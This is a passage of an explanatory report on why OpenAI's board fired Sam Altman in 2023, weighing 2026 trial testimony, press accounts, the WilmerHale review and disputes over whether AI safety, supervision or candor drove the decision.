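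Toner, in testimony that Field reported, complained that Murati had been "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize "that she was the wind". Murati says she acted to save the company. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. Her behavior makes sense if she thought Altman was a difficult and sometimes deceptive boss whose removal would be worse than his staying, but she could have told her colleagues that.

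The former directors kept to their account. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quoted Toner's video testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. The jurors also heard McCauley speak about the decision to fire him. A pattern is a legitimate reason to lose trust in someone, and it would explain why the directors struggled to name one decisive lie in November 2023. It is also hard to rebut, because Altman could explain away any single incident without refuting the overall charge. Toner herself said he always had an innocuous explanation.

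On the stand, Altman rejected the other witnesses' picture of him and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", and he acknowledged having heard people call him a liar, Bloomberg Government reported. These general denials are hard to reconcile with a December 2023 Bloomberg report that Altman, while negotiating his return, offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The report's sources were anonymous, and people offer apologies in negotiations for many reasons, but the offer would be odd if he thought he had misrepresented nobody.

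No document has settled the matter. A columnist in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) saw no smoking gun in the first two weeks of the trial. Several named witnesses have now said under oath that Altman misled people, which is far more than the Times could offer in 2023. But the witnesses had talked to one another, and much of what Sutskever and the directors knew came from Murati. There is fairly strong evidence that Altman told colleagues inconsistent things, but weaker evidence of how often he deliberately lied to the board.

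### The call from Nadella

One scene in the December article reads very differently now. Minutes before the board announced the firing, Murati called Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to warn him that it was coming and that she would be interim chief executive. Scott had someone get Nadella out of a meeting. Nadella called Murati to ask about the board's reasoning, but she "didn't have answers," Mickle and colleagues wrote.

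Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo, discussed removing Altman with Sutskever, and spoken to the directors herself. She could at least have made a very good guess about why the board fired Altman, but most readers would have thought she was as baffled as Nadella.

The sentence may still be literally true. Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance, and Murati testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification. Her text to Altman saying "They've walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you" came only on the Sunday night. So on the Friday she may have known the complaints without knowing which of them had decided the vote, or what the board would let her repeat to its largest investor.

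The sourcing explains how the reporters could have missed the rest. They attributed Nadella's question to three people with knowledge of the call. Someone on Microsoft's end could accurately report that Murati gave no explanation, but could not know whether she had one. The phrase "didn't have answers" implies that she had none. If the reporters asked Murati, she had no reason to correct that impression. The independent directors could have corrected it, but their lawyer had advised them to say little, and naming her would have exposed an executive who was working for Altman again.

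Murati may appear in the December article a second time. Several paragraphs before the phone call, the reporters wrote, "Other employees have also complained to the board about Altman's behavior," and she was probably one of them. If the reporters knew that and had promised not to identify her, they should not have implied that she did not know what was happening. More likely they did not know yet, and learned it only when someone agreed to talk about her before the March article.

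## Whether AI safety was a reason for the firing

Mickle and colleagues opened the December article by describing the firing as the culmination of years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and others who saw "a once-in-a-lifetime profit and prestige bonanza". That account is hard to reconcile with D'Angelo's answer of "No" when Nadella asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. It would have been an odd answer to give Microsoft's chief executive if Altman had been putting the public in danger for profit.

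D'Angelo was speaking generally, and he may only have meant that Altman had not committed a crime. His answer makes a hidden scandal unlikely, but the directors could still have disagreed with Altman about safety.

### The evidence for a clash over safety

Two people told the reporters that some directors thought ChatGPT's success was "antithetical to creating safe AI". Sutskever "had become fearful that the technology could wipe out humanity". The independent directors "were united by a concern that AI could become more intelligent than humans", and Toner belonged to the "effective altruist community", which the reporters described as believing that AI might eventually destroy humanity. In November, Metz and colleagues had described the disagreement more mildly, writing that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion and wanted to balance growth with safety.

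Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers people face, but others work on causes like providing malaria nets, so the article's description fits only part of the movement.

Most of this evidence is about the directors' beliefs, and Altman had said he believed much the same. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal. He and Musk founded OpenAI partly because of that worry. Only the unease about ChatGPT's success suggests a disagreement with Altman, and the reporters did not say any director gave it as a reason for firing him.

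The idea that safety was behind the firing was also useful to Altman's allies. According to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications adviser who helped Altman that weekend, insisted that rogue effective altruists had staged a coup. Hoffman told Nadella that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". The safety explanation could make the directors look principled or fanatical, which may help explain why it spread so easily.

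### The model, the pace and the board's ability to supervise

People who say that safety caused the firing may mean that the directors feared a particular model, that they thought OpenAI was moving too fast, or that they could not supervise its safety mission because they did not believe its chief executive. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

Almost no evidence supports the idea that a frightening model led to the firing. The rumor in November 2023 was about Q*, a new OpenAI algorithm. Toner has denied that a technical advance alarmed the board, and the directors who voted for the firing do not mention one in their reported testimony. They also made Murati, who oversaw the company's technology, interim chief executive, which would have been a strange choice if they had removed Altman because of a dangerous model.

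There is a better case that the pace of AI development was a reason. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the safety researcher Jan Leike emailed directors that the company was "going off the rails on its mission". He said it put products and revenue first, research to make its models more capable second, and safety third. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that the board should increase its scrutiny. When Murati would not stay on as interim chief, the directors turned to Shear, who had spoken publicly in favor of developing AI slowly.

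But Shear was an emergency choice. The board first chose Murati, who had been chief technology officer when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a board that mainly wanted to slow the company down would hardly have done that. During the weekend, the independent directors said they were open to Altman's return if the two sides could agree on new board members. They were under great pressure by then, but the offer suggests they thought stronger supervision might solve the problem.

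The board's own statements focused on supervision. Its announcement on the Friday said that Altman's lack of candor had hindered "its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Its second statement, on the Sunday, which Field quoted, said that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to "effectively supervise the company". That night Murati texted Altman that the directors just did not want his "hand on agi". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than people, so on her account the directors were worried about who would control a future technology.

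McCauley gave a similar explanation in the deposition jurors saw in May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she listed "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also said "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" for AI safety. Concern about safety may therefore explain why the directors took the alleged dishonesty so seriously, even if they did not disagree with Altman about any particular product.

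Toner said in her 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The New Yorker described what may be one of those occasions. In December 2022 Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of the unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for specific tasks, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

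As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. Neither lapse caused a security crisis, but both are strong evidence for the complaint about supervision. The directors discovered the first because Toner asked for paperwork, and McCauley heard about the second by chance. Altman could have been mistaken about the approvals. Robertson and colleagues reported Toner's testimony that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that they were fairly careless at first.

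### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

Witnesses have described another safety episode under oath. In 2023 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. The company's internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release, but Altman reportedly told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need its approval, and cited Kwon, the company's lawyer. When she asked Kwon on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal".

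Murati confirmed the core of this in her deposition. She testified that Altman had said the legal department had decided the model could skip the DSB, and that this was untrue (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She made sure the model went through the DSB anyway, to be safe.

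Her testimony is good evidence that Altman told her something false, but weaker evidence that he lied, because she could not know how he had understood his conversation with Kwon. Kwon's puzzled reply would fit a misunderstanding as well as a lie.

Sutskever, who had heard the story from Murati, knew much less about it than his memo implied. At his deposition he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever answered that he had thought he knew at the time but now realized he had not.

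Some of that confusion lasted into the trial. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The first assumption conflicts with Murati's testimony that the model did go through the DSB. The second is close to what she described, and Schizer's point still matters for a nonprofit with a safety mission, because if executives cannot trust what they are told about which reviews are required, a model might one day skip a review it needed.

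Murati's complaint, which she called "completely management related", was that Altman did not lead clearly and undermined her ability to do her job. She did not present the episode as a dispute about safety, and although she had the most direct knowledge of it, she still wanted him to remain chief executive. The directors had grounds to take it more seriously than she did, because their job was to make sure such procedures worked, but they can't cite her as someone who opposed Altman over safety.

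### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to review the firing. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the firing. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about "product safety or security", how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners. The lawyers concluded that the board's public statement on 17 November had accurately described its decision and reasons. They also found that the directors had expected the firing to reduce internal management problems and had not anticipated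 that it would destabilize the company.

The review criticized the directors for acting on an "abridged timeframe", without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or an opportunity for Altman to answer their concerns. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

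These findings only partly clear Altman. A board can have good reason to fire a chief executive without being obliged to. The lawyers endorsed the board's statement as an account of its reasons, but the summary includes no finding on whether Altman had been candid. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

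The summary contradicts the claims about a feared model and the pace of work, but it does not rule out the claim about supervision. A director with no complaint about the safety of any current product could still worry that Altman would not tell her the truth about a future one.

OpenAI never released a full report, and in 2026 The New Yorker reported that nobody had written one. People involved in the review said the lawyers had given their findings orally to Summers and Taylor, and a person close to it said this was partly on the advice of the two men's personal attorneys. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee said the investigators were interested in the board drama and "not the history of his integrity". Others were uncomfortable sharing concerns because they thought the investigators had done too little to protect their anonymity.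 The magazine also reported that the review had spent much of its effort looking for clear criminality.

Critics also had reason to doubt the committee's independence from Altman. While negotiating his return, he had proposed to Nadella by text a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo in which "bret handles the investigation".

Taylor answered that the review had been "thorough and independent" and that the oral briefings left "no need for a formal written report". Some of the lawyers involved also defended the review as careful and comprehensive. Sutskever testified that the investigators had interviewed him and that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he had been too removed from the process to judge its integrity. But Zilis told the court that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really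 happened.

Outsiders cannot check the review's findings without a written report, and OpenAI's summary alone would be weak evidence of why the board fired Altman. But the summary's explanation largely matches that of Toner and McCauley, who lost their board seats. They also say they had stopped trusting Altman, even though they had strong reason to contradict a review that helped him.

### The exchange in The Economist

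The argument over safety resumed in May 2024, when Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that they had once hoped OpenAI's structure could be a blueprint for responsible development. They had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they called on governments to regulate AI. They stood by the firing, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also thought Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for the company.

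Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They agreed that AI needed effective regulation but rejected the former directors' account of events at OpenAI. They wrote that the WilmerHale review had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. They had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. They regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that the review had already examined.

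The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called this an attack on a straw man, because the old board had complained about candor and had never claimed an immediate safety emergency. He was right that Taylor and Summers avoided the main charge. They quoted WilmerHale's finding about safety but left out its finding about the loss of trust. They also changed the meaning of the safety finding, which concerned what had motivated the directors, whereas "necessitated" concerns whether Altman's removal was justified. And even if Altman was open with the people who had just reinstated him, that is weak evidence of how he treated their predecessors.

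Toner and McCauley had made this confusion more likely, though. They defended the firing in an article about profit and safety, which cited the loss of safety staff after the two had left the board. The staff departures might show that OpenAI needed closer supervision, but they came too late to have been a reason for firing Altman in November 2023.

### "The destruction of the company"

On the afternoon of the firing, Toner had already made a remark to executives that her critics could use against her. Metz and colleagues paraphrased her as saying that if the company was destroyed, that "could be consistent with its mission". Mickle and colleagues quoted her directly: "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Sutskever remembered a blunter exchange, in which the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would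 be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

The difference matters because "could be" is a statement of principle, while the version Sutskever remembered sounds like a willingness to let OpenAI collapse that weekend. In 2024 Toner said that a lot of people, "us included", had not wanted the company to fall apart. Marcus defended her by saying that what the directors preferred was different from what they would accept in the worst case. The directors restored Altman rather than lose almost the entire staff, which supports his defense. But on the Sunday night Murati had texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

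OpenAI's charter supports Toner's position as a principle. In it, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI had therefore accepted that it might one day have to give up its business. A director whose duty was to humanity could not promise to keep the company alive whatever happened.

Kwon objected, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". That is too strong as a general rule, but he had a better case about that weekend. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Nobody had identified a danger that the company's collapse would prevent. By Monday it was also clear that much of the staff might continue their work at Microsoft, whose directors had no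 comparable duty to humanity. Toner could not have known about Microsoft's offer on the Friday, but she was speaking to executives who feared for the company, and her principle, though defensible, did little to reassure them.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

Over the same weekend, the directors considered giving OpenAI's leadership to a competitor. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. During the crisis, Reuters cited two people briefed on the matter in reporting that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that Amodei had declined both.

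The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify. He said the talks ended very quickly. He also said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

Before raising the merger talks, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, and then about the funder's link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. The questions implied that Toner had wanted to hand the company to her own circle. The talks suggest that the directors would have been comfortable with leaders known for their concern about safety. But if they had fired Altman to bring in Anthropic, they would presumably have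 dealt with the practical obstacles beforehand. Sutskever, who had started the discussions about firing Altman and feared that AI could wipe out humanity, was "very unhappy" about the proposal. When the lawyer asked why he did not want the merger, he said, "I just didn't want to."
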